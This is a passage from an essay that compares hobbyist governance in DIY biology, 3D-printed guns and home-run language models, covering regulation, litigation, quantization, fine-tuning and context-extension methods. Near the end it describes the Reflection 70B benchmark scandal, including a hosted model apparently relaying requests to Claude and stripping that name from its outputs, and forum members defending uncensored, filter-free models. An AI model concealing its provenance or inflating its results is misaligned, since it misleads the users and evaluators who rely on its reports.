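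The FBI's network didn't help here because its contacts could report secret activity, while both men wanted as large an audience as possible. The community's disapproval didn't stop them either, since neither depended on a community laboratory. Disapproval did have some effect on other hobbyists. Canadian hobbyists often mentioned Zayner without being asked, to distinguish themselves from him, and one was pleased that the regulators understood the difference.

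Regulators mainly targeted sales. In November 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that selling gene therapies, or kits for making them, for self-administration was illegal. California then passed a law, in force from 2020, that requires sellers of gene-therapy kits to state that the kits aren't for self-administration. The state also investigated Zayner for practising medicine without a licence, apparently without bringing charges. These measures largely didn't cover people who injected themselves with something they had made.

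The Covid-19 pandemic tested the norms again when thousands of volunteers gathered on the online platform Just One Giant Lab to work on tests and treatments. Within weeks, a board of ten biosafety advisers, including Kuiken, had written 15 pages of guidelines, which ruled out testing on people without formal approval. When a group that had published instructions for a homemade vaccine wanted to join, the platform refused. This deprived the group of an audience and some respectability, but it already had its own website and could continue its work.

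The platform also gave out small grants, and applicants had to tick a box confirming that they had read the guidelines. Researchers later interviewed 12 project participants. Eight of the nine who knew about the guidelines had received a grant, and none of the three who didn't know had received one. Tying the guidelines to grants seems to have spread awareness of them better than publishing them, though the sample is tiny and knowing about guidelines doesn't mean following them. Later in 2020, a group of organisers released a 250-page biosafety handbook, which covers much of what the 2011 codes left out.

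Self-injection has since become far more common in a related hobby. Self-described biohackers buy unapproved peptides (short chains of amino acids) labelled for research only, and inject them on advice from Reddit and Discord. The Food and Drug Administration sent more than 50 warning letters to sellers and compounding pharmacies in 2024 and 2025. Most of these buyers have presumably never visited a community laboratory or read its code of ethics.

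### Did regulation shrink the British scene?

Eireiner interviewed 23 hobbyists in Canada, Britain and Germany, and the three countries treat the hobby quite differently.

| Country | Approach | State of the hobby |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | The public health agency hosted national summits in 2016 and 2020 and added no new rules | Several laboratories survived the pandemic; Montreal's closed in 2022 |
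| Britain | Anyone doing genetic modification must notify the regulator; little other contact | Peaked around 2016–17; few laboratories left |
| Germany | Genetic engineering only in approved laboratories | Fairly lively; most laboratories avoid genetic modification |

Canadian hobbyists viewed their regulators more favorably than hobbyists elsewhere did. Like the FBI, Canada's health agency wanted to find out how much of a threat the hobby posed, and it called the first summit partly for that reason. But it approached hobbyists as a health body and left them feeling trusted. Germany was the strictest country. Kolodziejczyk and Malone (2018) describe an official statement there reminding science enthusiasts that they may not do genetic engineering outside designated laboratories.

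Britain's notification rules are a possible but unproven explanation for the decline of do-it-yourself biology there. Under regulations from 2014, a laboratory must assess the risks and notify the Health and Safety Executive before it starts any genetic modification. By 2022 only two community laboratories, in London and Cambridge, had done so.

But the 2014 regulations replaced similar ones from 2000, so notification was already compulsory when London Biohackspace started in 2011 and while the scene was growing. Germany also counts against the theory, because its rules are at least as strict and its groups held up better, partly by meeting online. Organisers in Britain instead cited high rents, a shortage of trained volunteers, and the pandemic, which cut both fees and volunteers. One laboratory in Manchester moved on to other things. An organiser told Eireiner that "nothing policy related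 in the UK" had been a barrier.

Other British members described compliance as costly and the entry barriers to genetic engineering as very high. Eireiner spoke to only seven people in Britain, found mostly through events and surviving groups, so anyone who gave up because of the paperwork would be hard to find. Regulation probably kept some laboratories from doing genetic modification and may have made the hobby less attractive, but it's unlikely to have been the main reason laboratories closed. A yearly count of laboratories, with their rents and notifications, would test this properly, but there doesn't seem to be one.

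### What a clean record is worth

No serious accident at a community laboratory seems to have become public in about 15 years. Forecasts of disaster have also proved wrong. According to Grushkin and colleagues, a congressional commission predicted in 2008 that there would be a bioterrorist attack on the United States by 2013, but none occurred.

A clean safety record is stronger evidence against common harms than against rare ones. Suppose that 3,000 people did hands-on work for ten years, or 30,000 person-years, without a serious accident. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by 30,000, or one accident per 10,000 person-years. If only one accident in ten ever became known, the rate could be one per 1,000 person-years. Community laboratories don't have to report accidents to any central register, and people working alone are the most likely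 to keep quiet about them.

The record also contains very little dangerous work. If 6% of those person-years involved Level 2 materials, as in the 2013 survey, only 1,800 of them are evidence about the risks of such work. Its true accident rate could be as high as one per 600 person-years, even if every accident was reported. That might be tolerable for cuts and minor infections, but it would be far too high for an infection that could spread to strangers, and a released organism, like a downloaded model, can't be recalled.

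The record is decent evidence that teaching people to put a glowing gene into harmless bacteria is safe, but poor evidence of what the same people would do with more powerful tools. In the 2013 survey, 43% of hobbyists favoured government oversight in the future, against 25% who wanted more of it at the time, and some linked the change to what the technology would make possible.

The technical limits are weakening. Small machines that synthesise short pieces of DNA are now on sale, which could eventually let people avoid the suppliers' checks. The US government had planned to make federally funded researchers buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, but an executive order paused the plan in May 2025, and the deadline for a replacement passed without one. AI also supplies some of the expertise that amateurs lacked. An agent built on OpenAI's o3, already an old model, designed DNA segments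 that researchers validated in a laboratory. In early 2026 the authorities found an illegal laboratory in a house in Las Vegas. It doesn't seem to have belonged to a hobbyist, but it shows that someone can run a laboratory at home without a community laboratory's permission.

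## 3D-printed guns: files that courts and websites tried to withdraw

A community laboratory can turn people away because it controls the benches and materials, but printing a gun mainly requires a printer, which can cost as little as several hundred dollars, and a design file, which can be copied for free. The number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from an estimated 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026).

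Of the five older hobbies, 3D printing guns is the most like open-weight AI. Once strangers have downloaded a gun file, neither its publisher nor a court can find every copy, and the same is true of re-uploaded image models and uncensored language models. But a gun file has to be made into an object, which takes some time and skill and leaves something for the police to find, whereas a model works as soon as someone runs it. A gun file also has very few uses, so the public loses less when it disappears than when a general-purpose model does. Still, governments have been trying to withdraw gun files for more than a decade, which is a longer record than exists for AI models.

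### The first pistol and the order to take it down

In 2012 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, founded Defense Distributed with some friends to publish gun designs. That December, after the school shooting at Sandy Hook, the design-sharing site Thingiverse removed files for gun parts. Defense Distributed responded by opening its own site for such files.

In early May 2013, Defense Distributed published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days, the State Department told the company to take them down while officials worked out whether it had needed an export licence. The department considered posting the files the same as exporting weapons data, because foreigners could download them. Defense Distributed complied, but by then people had downloaded the Liberator about 100,000 times in two days, and copies were on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. Even if 99%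 of downloaders had deleted the file, about 1,000 copies would have been left, and any one of them could be uploaded again.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the demand was censorship. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the restriction, partly because files that went online during the case would stay there forever, whatever the final judgment. That is a good argument for blocking a first release, but it was much weaker here because the files had already been released three years earlier.

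In mid-2018 the Trump administration settled, agreeing to let the company publish and to pay nearly $40,000 of its legal costs. Several states sued at once, and on 31 July Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the settlement from taking effect. In November 2019 he ruled the policy change unlawful because the government hadn't given Congress the required notice or properly justified the change. The government then moved control of most such files to the Commerce Department, whose rules still require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files on the open internet. Lasnik blocked the transfer too, but an appeals court overturned him in 2021, ruling that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision.

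After six years of litigation, the courts had ruled mostly on administrative procedure and had left largely unresolved whether a gun file is speech.

### Is a gun file speech?

That question came up in New Jersey, in a dispute that *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) covers from the 2018 settlement onwards. In July 2018 the state's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing gun files for New Jersey residents. The company took the files off its website and for the next few months mailed them to customers on USB drives. In November the state made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who isn't a licensed manufacturer.

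The argument that the First Amendment covers the files goes back to lawsuits over encryption. In the 1990s the US government also required a licence to post encryption software online, and two professors challenged the rule. In 1999 one appeals court held that encryption source code (the version that people can read) was expressive because cryptographers use it to state and test ideas, but the court later withdrew the opinion. In 2000 another compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. In 2001 a third accepted that programmers communicate through code, but still upheld a ban on sharing a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

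Judge Krause (2026), writing for a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit appeals court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, rejected the comparison between code and music. A score is expressive every time someone plays it, the opinion reasons, whereas code can make something happen without expressing anything. Robbing a bank might be a good way to teach bank robbery, but it is still a crime. The opinion also relies on cases about aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products even though they are full of information.

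The court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code. Whether a file is covered depends on what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. Defense Distributed had argued that its files were "mere information stores" that don't run by themselves. But its complaint listed file types without explaining what each one does, and the company turned down a chance to add the details, so the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the gun files were covered.

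The decision has a limited effect because the government can still restrict a file that the First Amendment covers if it can justify the restriction, as it did in the DVD case. The encryption cases are a fairly favorable precedent for publishers of readable source code, but less so for publishers of files that only a machine would read. The court didn't consider model weights. Under its test, they would probably count as mostly functional, because they are long lists of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning, though their publishers could argue that researchers learn from them.

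Lawyers disagree about who won. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code. Defense Distributed (2026), in its petition to the Supreme Court, says that appeals courts are split and asks whether communicative code needs any "additional indicia of expressiveness" to qualify for protection. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the justices asked it to, which is a small sign of interest. The state filed its opposition on 25 November. In early December, the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) showed no decision on whether to hear the case.

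### Where the files went

Websites could act faster than courts. In August 2018 Facebook began blocking links to gun files, and Amazon removed a printed book that contained the Liberator's code. (The book was presumably a joke about free speech, but it was also a fair test of where people draw the line.)

The files went to file-sharing networks, software-hosting sites and chat groups, and the groups moved when a company closed their accounts. Thingiverse's ban hadn't kept gun parts off its own site. In 2025, more than 12 years after first removing them, Thingiverse agreed to screen uploads automatically after Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, approached it. Bragg also urged printer companies to act, according to Michigan Public's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025).

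A ban by a popular site probably keeps the files from people who would only have found them by accident. This is a guess, because there don't seem to be download counts from before and after a ban, either for the banning site or for its rivals.

New Jersey's law changed the behaviour of at least one publisher. Krause notes that Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020 with screening that turns away New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence and everybody outside the United States. Defense Distributed is easy to threaten because it has an address, employees and lawyers, unlike somebody who uploads the same file under a made-up name.

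### What designers check and what they won't

Designers in this hobby, which calls itself 3D2A after the Second Amendment, take some precautions to protect its members. They commonly have volunteers test a new design before general release, and they publish warnings and known failures with the files, because a gun that fails can injure the person holding it. The Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge* describes a fully printed gun as unlikely to survive more than a few shots. But the hobby has no failure records comparable to those of the rocketry clubs, so it's hard to say how well the testing works.

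Designers of 3D-printed guns mostly refuse to police who downloads their designs or why. Many publish them specifically to arm people whose governments forbid them to own guns. A German designer known as JStark released a widely copied gun with that aim. Police searched his home in 2021, and he died soon afterwards, apparently of natural causes. Others have kept making the gun, including rebels fighting Myanmar's military government and criminals in Europe.

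Some of von Hippel's medical device makers hold back risky designs. Gun designers generally publish theirs to everyone, and there is no sign of a norm that protects people who might be shot. After Brian Thompson, the head of UnitedHealthcare, was shot dead in December 2024, police said the weapon was probably 3D-printed. CBS News reports that the man charged with the killing became something of a folk hero in the 3D2A community.

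### How many guns the police recover

"Ghost gun" is the usual name for a homemade gun without a serial number, whether it is built from a kit or 3D-printed. Kit companies sell most of the parts, so the buyer only has to finish the gun. A printed gun starts from a file, although many of the guns that police call printed also contain factory-made parts.

Printed guns are still rare, but their number is growing quickly. Police in 20 cities recovered 32 at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to data collected by Everytown, a gun-control group, and reported by Michigan Public. In New York City, recoveries rose from 33 in 2023 to 123 in 2024. Everytown's wider data cover nearly 350,000 crime guns from more than 50 cities over the five years, or about 70,000 a year. If a third of those came from the 20 cities, printed guns made up roughly 1.4% of crime guns there in 2024. Police have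 also become better at recognising printed guns, which may explain some of the tenfold rise.

For all ghost guns there are two longer series. The national one comes from ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, published by the same bureau that fought the rocketry clubs over propellant. It counts only weapons that police submitted for tracing, and it also includes conversion devices, which are small parts that make a gun fire automatically. The California figures come from the state's justice department, by way of Campus Safety's *What Are Ghost Guns and Are They Being Used in School Shootings?*

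| Year | Traced nationally | Conversion devices among them | Remainder | Ghost guns recovered in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 | 1,572 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 | 5,490 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 | 10,877 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 | 10,098 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 | 8,340 |

Neither series separates printed guns from guns made from kits. ATF improved its tracing system to report printed weapons better, but only in August 2024, after the years covered here.

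### Did the rules on kits work?

In August 2022 a federal rule began treating most kits as guns, which required sellers to hold a licence, put serial numbers on the kits and run background checks on buyers. The Trace (2025) reports that recoveries rose by less than 1% in 2023, the smallest increase in seven years. It also found at least four of 12 online retailers still selling kits.

The table suggests that the rule, or something else, did better than that. Excluding conversion devices, the national total fell by 11% in 2023, though ATF's tables give different numbers of conversion devices, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. California's count fell by 17% that year, but it had peaked in 2021, before the federal rule. California also had its own law and several lawsuits against sellers, and murders across the country fell by nearly 12% in 2023. Fewer shootings would mean fewer ghost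 guns at crime scenes even without restrictions on the kits.

The evidence is better for one company, Polymer80 of Nevada, which was the best-known maker of kits. Los Angeles sued it and got a $5 million settlement in 2023, and The Republic's *Gun safety advocates warn of a surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons* attributes its closure to the federal rule, the lawsuits and state bans together. According to Everytown, police recovered 43% fewer Polymer80 guns in 2024 than in 2022. Murders fell by about 25% over those two years, so the drop was much larger than the fall in murders alone would predict. Some buyers will have switched to other brands, which this count leaves out.

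Some people probably switched to printing instead. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, another gun-control organisation, told NPR that printed guns were growing fastest in places with the strictest gun laws, and had mattered less where guns were easier to get. But so far, pressure on kit companies seems to have reduced the supply of ghost guns by more than printing has replaced. California alone recovered about 2,500 fewer ghost guns in 2023 than in 2021, while the 20 cities recovered fewer than 300 more printed guns in 2024 than in 2020. Police would have to be missing most printed guns for the increase to cancel out the fall. Printing is catching up, though from a very low base.

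The Supreme Court upheld the rule on kits in March 2025, but in August 2026 a federal judge in Texas barred the government from enforcing parts of it against Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation's members. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), the order also covers future members, so people can apparently get its protection by joining the foundation.

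### Laws on files, people and printers

No comparable result exists for laws against files. New Jersey's has been in force since 2018, but the published figures don't allow a comparison of printed-gun recoveries there with those in similar states that did not restrict the files. New York City's increase in 2024 came after the state had banned guns without serial numbers, so a ban on the weapon didn't stop the growth.

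New York went further in May 2026. According to The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files, Aims at 3D-Printers Capable of Using* (2026), the state banned distributing gun files, and also banned possessing them with intent to make guns without a manufacturer's licence. That intent will be difficult to prove unless the police are already in the person's home for another reason, which is how they usually find printed guns. In one ATF case, investigators were looking into a convicted felon in Wisconsin who traded guns for methamphetamine when they found several printers in his basement, along with a plastic pistol that an airport metal detector missed. He got 46 months in prison. Two suspects in Ohio came to notice during an investigation into extremism, and one of them got 71 months for selling homemade guns and related offences. These people were dealers more than hobbyists, and they got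 caught through their customers and associates.

Legal action against designers and publishers is newer. In February 2026, California's attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney sued several publishers of gun files under state law. The free-speech argument is likely to matter in that case too, and this time the court may have to examine the files themselves.

New York and California have also passed laws regulating the printers themselves. New York's would require printers to carry software that compares each design with a library of gun parts and rejects similar ones. ABC News reports that this requirement can't start before 2029, and a panel of experts can delay it further if the technology isn't ready. California followed in September with the Firearm Printing Prevention Act, which its sponsor said "stops these weapons at the source" (*Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety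 Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026)). Its requirement that printers block firearm printing depends on a technical standard that the standards body ASTM hasn't written yet, and it exempts existing machines (Morales (2026), *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*).

People in the industry disagree about whether this can work. An employee of Physna, which sells shape-matching software, told the Associated Press that the method was mature and ready to use. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports both states' legislation but says "it's not going to work" because criminals will alter their designs or print them elsewhere.

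False alarms are the other difficulty. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, notes the risk that printers will reject ordinary machine parts. Suppose that one print job in 10,000 is for a gun part, and that the software catches 95% of those while wrongly rejecting one in 200 of the other jobs. Out of a million jobs, it would stop 95 gun parts and about 5,000 harmless items such as brackets, hinges and toys. Hobbyists with no interest in guns would then have a reason to disable the software, and they are the people best able to work out how.

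DJI's no-fly limits, the nearest precedent, were useful against drone owners who didn't know they were doing anything wrong, but people who print guns almost always do so deliberately. Software updates also extended DJI's limits to drones that people already owned, whereas California exempts every printer sold before its requirement begins.

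## Language models at home: what hobbyists invented and which rules they enforce

The first powerful language model that hobbyists could inspect and modify reached them as the Liberator had, as a file that its owner couldn't withdraw. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. It published the code but gave the weights only to researchers it approved one by one. A week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and somebody else proposed on Meta's code page that the company add the link to its instructions.

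Meta stood by its release policy, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told the site that Meta was "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. His description was out of date within about a week, because ordinary people were running LLaMA on laptops.

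### From a leaked file to a laptop

The dates below come mostly from two accounts written at the time. The first is *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, by the programmer Willison (2023). The second is a leaked memo by a Google researcher, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* while saying that they disagreed with it.

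| 2023 | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | LLaMA's weights appear on 4chan | Unknown |
| 10 March | llama.cpp runs the 7-billion model on a laptop | Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia |
| 12 March | The same model runs on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny cheap computer, at 10 seconds a token | Artem Andreenko |
| 13 March | It runs on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds a token | Anish Thite |
| 13 March | Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions | Stanford University |
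| Mid-March | alpaca-lora does the same training with an adapter, within hours, on one gaming card | Eric Wang |
| 19 March | Vicuna, a chat model trained for $300 | Several universities |
| 25 March | GPT4All, a chat model trained for $100 | Nomic, a company |
| 3 April | Koala, another chat model trained for $100 | University of California, Berkeley |

(The memo dates llama.cpp to 18 March, but Willison was already using it on the 10th.)

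Meta's code needed Nvidia graphics hardware. Gerganov rewrote the part that runs the model so that it worked on an ordinary processor, and shrank the weights to about 4 bits each. The program stored one precise scale for each block of 32 weights and rounded every weight to one of 16 levels. With a scale of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.34 is stored as the whole number 3 and read back as 0.3. Including the scales, this took 5 bits per weight, which shrank the 7-billion-weight model from 14 GB to a little over 4 GB.

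Shrinking the file also makes the model faster. To produce each token, the computer has to read nearly all the weights, so a laptop that reads 100 GB a second can produce at most about 7 tokens a second with a 14 GB file and about 25 with a 4 GB file. Speeds on phones also rose quickly. Google's memo mentions 5 tokens a second on a Pixel 6, which would be 130 times the speed Thite got less than two months earlier, if both used the same model.

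The leaked LLaMA could only continue a piece of text. Alpaca was a version trained to answer requests, and Wang's adapter version let almost anyone with a good gaming computer repeat that training on their own examples. An adapter contains none of Meta's weights, so the memo concluded that people could share adapters without regard to Meta's licence, which then banned commercial use. LoRA therefore made training cheaper and the licence less effective at restricting use.

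Merging took even less computing power. Adapters are additions to the same grid of weights, so a hobbyist can apply two at once: W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Two fully fine-tuned models with the same parent can also be averaged, W′ = ½W₁ + ½W₂, with no training and no graphics card. The average usually works because both models' weights are still close to the parent's, whereas averaging two unrelated models gives noise. Hobbyists can't predict which merges will be good, so they make many and keep the best.

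A merged model can also inherit problems that its maker can't fix. OrangeMix is a popular family of merged models for drawing anime, made by an individual, WarriorMama777. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) report in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* that, according to OrangeMix's own page, many of its component models come from a leaked model whose training images might themselves be illegal to use.

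### Making a model read more

LLaMA could handle 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words. Its method of tracking word order was an obstacle to handling longer text. The model marks each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, like a clock with many hands. The fastest hand turns about 57 degrees with each token, and the slowest takes about 60,000 tokens to go round once. After token 2,048, the slow hands reach angles that never occurred in training, and the model's output becomes incoherent.

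In June 2023 a hobbyist called kaiokendev published a blog post showing that a model can handle longer text if every token's position is divided by a constant and the model is fine-tuned a little. Dividing by four fits 8,192 tokens into the original range of 2,048 positions, so token 8,000 is treated as being at position 2,000. Researchers at Meta had the same idea at the same time, and their paper, *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023), mentions that they heard about the blog post just before release.

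With this fix, the fast hand turns only 14 degrees between neighbouring tokens, so the model becomes worse at telling which of two nearby words came first. Models fine-tuned in this way began to degrade at about eight times the original length. The Reddit user bloc97 therefore suggested slowing the slow hands a lot and the fast ones hardly at all, which requires changing only one constant. Another user, emozilla, proposed slowing the hands only as much as the length of the current text requires, so that the model handles short texts as well as before.

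Then bloc97 replaced the single constant with an explicit rule. It counts how many full turns a hand makes within the original 2,048 tokens:

- More than 32 turns: leave the hand alone.
- Less than one turn: slow it by the full factor, s.
- Anything in between: blend the two in proportion.

With s = 4, a hand that makes 16 turns is 48% of the way from 1 to 32, so it keeps 0.48 + 0.52 × ¼, or about 61%, of its old speed. EleutherAI, a research group that volunteers started on a chat server, notes that this version first appeared publicly as a proposed change to someone's code on GitHub.

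Bloc97 and emozilla are Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle, who wrote up the method with two colleagues from EleutherAI and elsewhere. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) adds a step that concentrates the model's attention slightly as texts get longer, multiplying the attention scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)², or about 1.3 at s = 4. After 600 steps of extra training, versions of Llama 2, Meta's next model, could accept 128,000 tokens.

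Professional developers adopted these ideas quickly. Alibaba's Qwen 7B used emozilla's version before the paper came out. Meta's Code Llama made the same change as bloc97's first post, under a different name, though Meta may have reached it independently. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using YaRN to extend the context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with the same thresholds of 1 and 32. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) both report using YaRN to reach 131,072 tokens. Mellum2 applies it only to the layers that attend to the whole text.

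YaRN lets a model accept a long text, but it isn't enough to make the model use that text well. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) tested a small Qwen model on questions that combine three facts scattered through 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Adding YaRN without further training raised the model's score from 20.7% to 21.2%. Their training method, which builds on YaRN, raised it to 90.3%.

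### Hobbyists or companies?

In the table, individuals mostly made the model cheaper to run and fine-tune, while universities and a company produced the better-known chat models, although Google's memo gave much of the credit for that spring to "ordinary people". Microsoft researchers had invented LoRA in 2021, and all of that spring's work depended on weights that Meta had paid for.

That dependence has hardly changed. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, or about 240 years on a single chip. By contrast, the memo put the cost of an adapter at about $100. EleutherAI comes closest to being an exception. It released a 20-billion-parameter model with its data and code in 2022, but a cloud company donated the computing.

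Downloads are similarly concentrated. Choksi and colleagues cite earlier research in which fewer than 1% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for most downloads, with companies such as Meta and Google dominating. People download gpt-oss-120b roughly 500 times as often as nbeerbower's Gutenberg version of Gemma 2. Raw counts exaggerate the gap because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same popular files, but that can't explain all of a difference that large.

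Hobbyists had a larger effect on who can run a model and how soon. Gerganov's program appeared a week after the leak, and a good deal of home use still relies on it. The squeezing trick would have arrived without kaiokendev, since Meta had it too, but the refinements that DeepSeek and OpenAI use came from Reddit users. Home use would hardly exist without the companies' weights, and I would guess that without the hobbyists it would have come a year or so later, mostly through companies' apps.

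The two groups have also become harder to tell apart. OpenAI now shrinks its own models, and it trained gpt-oss at 4.25 bits per weight so that the smaller version runs in 16 GB of memory. It used an industry standard that also stores weights in blocks of 32 with a shared scale. In February 2026 the team behind llama.cpp joined Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *20th February 2026*, recalls Gerganov's original notes, which said the program "was hacked in an evening" and might not work. In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, so it may end up employing the maintainers of a program that became popular because it didn't need an Nvidia card. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use the site.

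The models have become much better too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap is now a matter of months, but it is wider for people at home because the best open models don't fit on a home computer. In 2025, gpt-oss-120b needed a graphics card with 80 GB of memory. It answered 80.1% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 71.5% for the smaller version that runs in 16 GB.

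Models run at home can follow the frontier closely on some tasks. In November 2026 a paper reported that leading closed models, especially GPT-6 Astra, could read the raw weights of another model and work out what it does. Willison (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did this on his laptop the next day with one of the paper's examples.

### Three million models and very few communities

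Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and over 3 million models, according to Huang. Nvidia's price is $12,930,300,000. (The odd figure seems to be a joke, since 129303 is the code number of the hugging-face emoji.)

Rocketry clubs and community laboratories could influence people because members kept coming back, so it matters whether similar groups form around models. Choksi and colleagues collected data on 1,122,334 models up to December 2024 and found that only 94,997 (8.5%) had at least one comment or proposed change. Among models with any discussion, activity lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people. Larger groups faded faster than small ones, the opposite of what usually happens with open-source software.

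Open models lack lasting communities partly because nobody can improve a finished model line by line. A programmer can fix a bug in somebody else's code, but volunteers on a model's page can mostly only tidy the documentation. When a better model comes out, users move to it. Choksi and colleagues followed users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, and found that discussion came in bursts, moving from each new release to the next. They conclude that the lack of lasting communities hinders governance.

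Many people who switch between models still meet on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum named after Meta's model. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from the forum, dating from March 2023 to January 2025, and closely analysed a sample of 134 posts with long discussions. This method is good for finding out what members argue about, but less good for measuring how often they follow a norm, and a single researcher did the coding.

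### What members expect of one another

Members mostly want things that work on their own machines. When somebody released WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tuned model with a new training recipe, commenters asked for other sizes. Several members donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared quantized copies. When updates to the software for running models repeatedly made old model files unusable, users complained and pushed for a single stable file format, GGUF. The maker of PocketPal, a phone app for running small models, published its code after encouragement from commenters.

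Hobbyists also expect credit. In a Reddit post quoted in the online guide *LLM Context Length Extension*, emozilla credits kaiokendev with the original idea. Peng and colleagues cite Reddit usernames alongside professors. Crediting others takes little effort, and credit is the main reward available to people who give their work away, so it isn't surprising that this norm seems to hold without much enforcement.

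Attitudes to licences are more mixed. Lee and colleagues found purists, who argue about which parts of a model a developer must release for it to count as open source, and pragmatists, who are grateful for any weights they can use. The pragmatists point out that licence limits rarely affect individuals. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for instance, excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

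Members value their own freedom to use a model and are much less strict about respecting its owner's wishes. The community grew out of a leak. Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was among the models with the most sustained discussion on Hugging Face up to late 2024. When Meta turned people down for access to Llama 3, others on the model's page pointed them to re-uploaded copies.

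Hobbyists enforce honesty about performance more actively than any other rule. When somebody posts impressive test results, experienced users ask whether the poster picked favourable tests, and report their own failures with the model. The poster usually responds by running new tests or releasing a better version.

### The Reflection affair

The best-known case began on 5 September 2024, when Matt Shumer, head of the small company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open model. It was Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, fine-tuned to write out its reasoning and to find and correct mistakes before answering. By Shumer's figures, it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several tests and scored 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One researcher quickly objected that more than 1% of the official answers in that set are wrong.

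The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the model did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1, and users of r/LocalLLaMA who compared the weights thought the file looked like the older Llama 3 with an adapter merged in. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and posted replacements, but doubts remained. He then gave some testers access to a version on a private server. It did better, but users who questioned it found signs that it was passing their requests to Claude, Anthropic's closed model. It also seemed to delete the word "Claude" from its answers.

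Shumer apologised within a week of the announcement. In October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had trained the model, denied using Claude but admitted that a bug in the testing code had inflated some scores. In his new tests, the model's score on GSM8K fell to about 95%, and its score on a harder maths test fell from about 80% to 71%. He also published the training data and code so others could check.

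Thousands of people had the same file and could run the same tests, so a false claim was easy to expose without a moderator or regulator stepping in, and those who exposed it gained standing. The private server was the only part outsiders couldn't inspect, and it is the part still in dispute. Shumer and Chaudhary ran companies and had customers to lose, so they probably answered faster than an anonymous uploader would have.

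The case was also unusual because Shumer had claimed to beat everyone. More than 90% of the models on Hugging Face attracted no comments, so a modest exaggeration about an obscure one would probably go unchallenged.

### Is misuse policed as strictly?

Hobbyists don't seem to police misuse. In the discussions that Lee and colleagues read, members supported unrestricted fine-tuning and saw little risk in misuse. They compared a model with safety filters to "a dull knife that can't cut", and defended uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play. The sample wouldn't include posts that moderators had already removed, and Reddit has its own rules against illegal material, so the study may have missed some policing.

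Members defend this position by arguing that bad actors will exist whatever anyone does about models. A restriction could still stop the casual ones, though. Members also argue that if governments forced models off Hugging Face, people would get them from places nobody checks, and one member contrasted trusted sites with "a random torrent". That worry is reasonable, although r/LocalLLaMA itself exists because a model spread by torrent.

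Hobbyists police false benchmarks more than misuse because a false benchmark wastes the time of forum readers, who can test the claim themselves. Misuse hurts outsiders and happens on private computers, where other members can't see it. The designers of 3D-printed guns make a similar distinction between members' safety and everyone else's.

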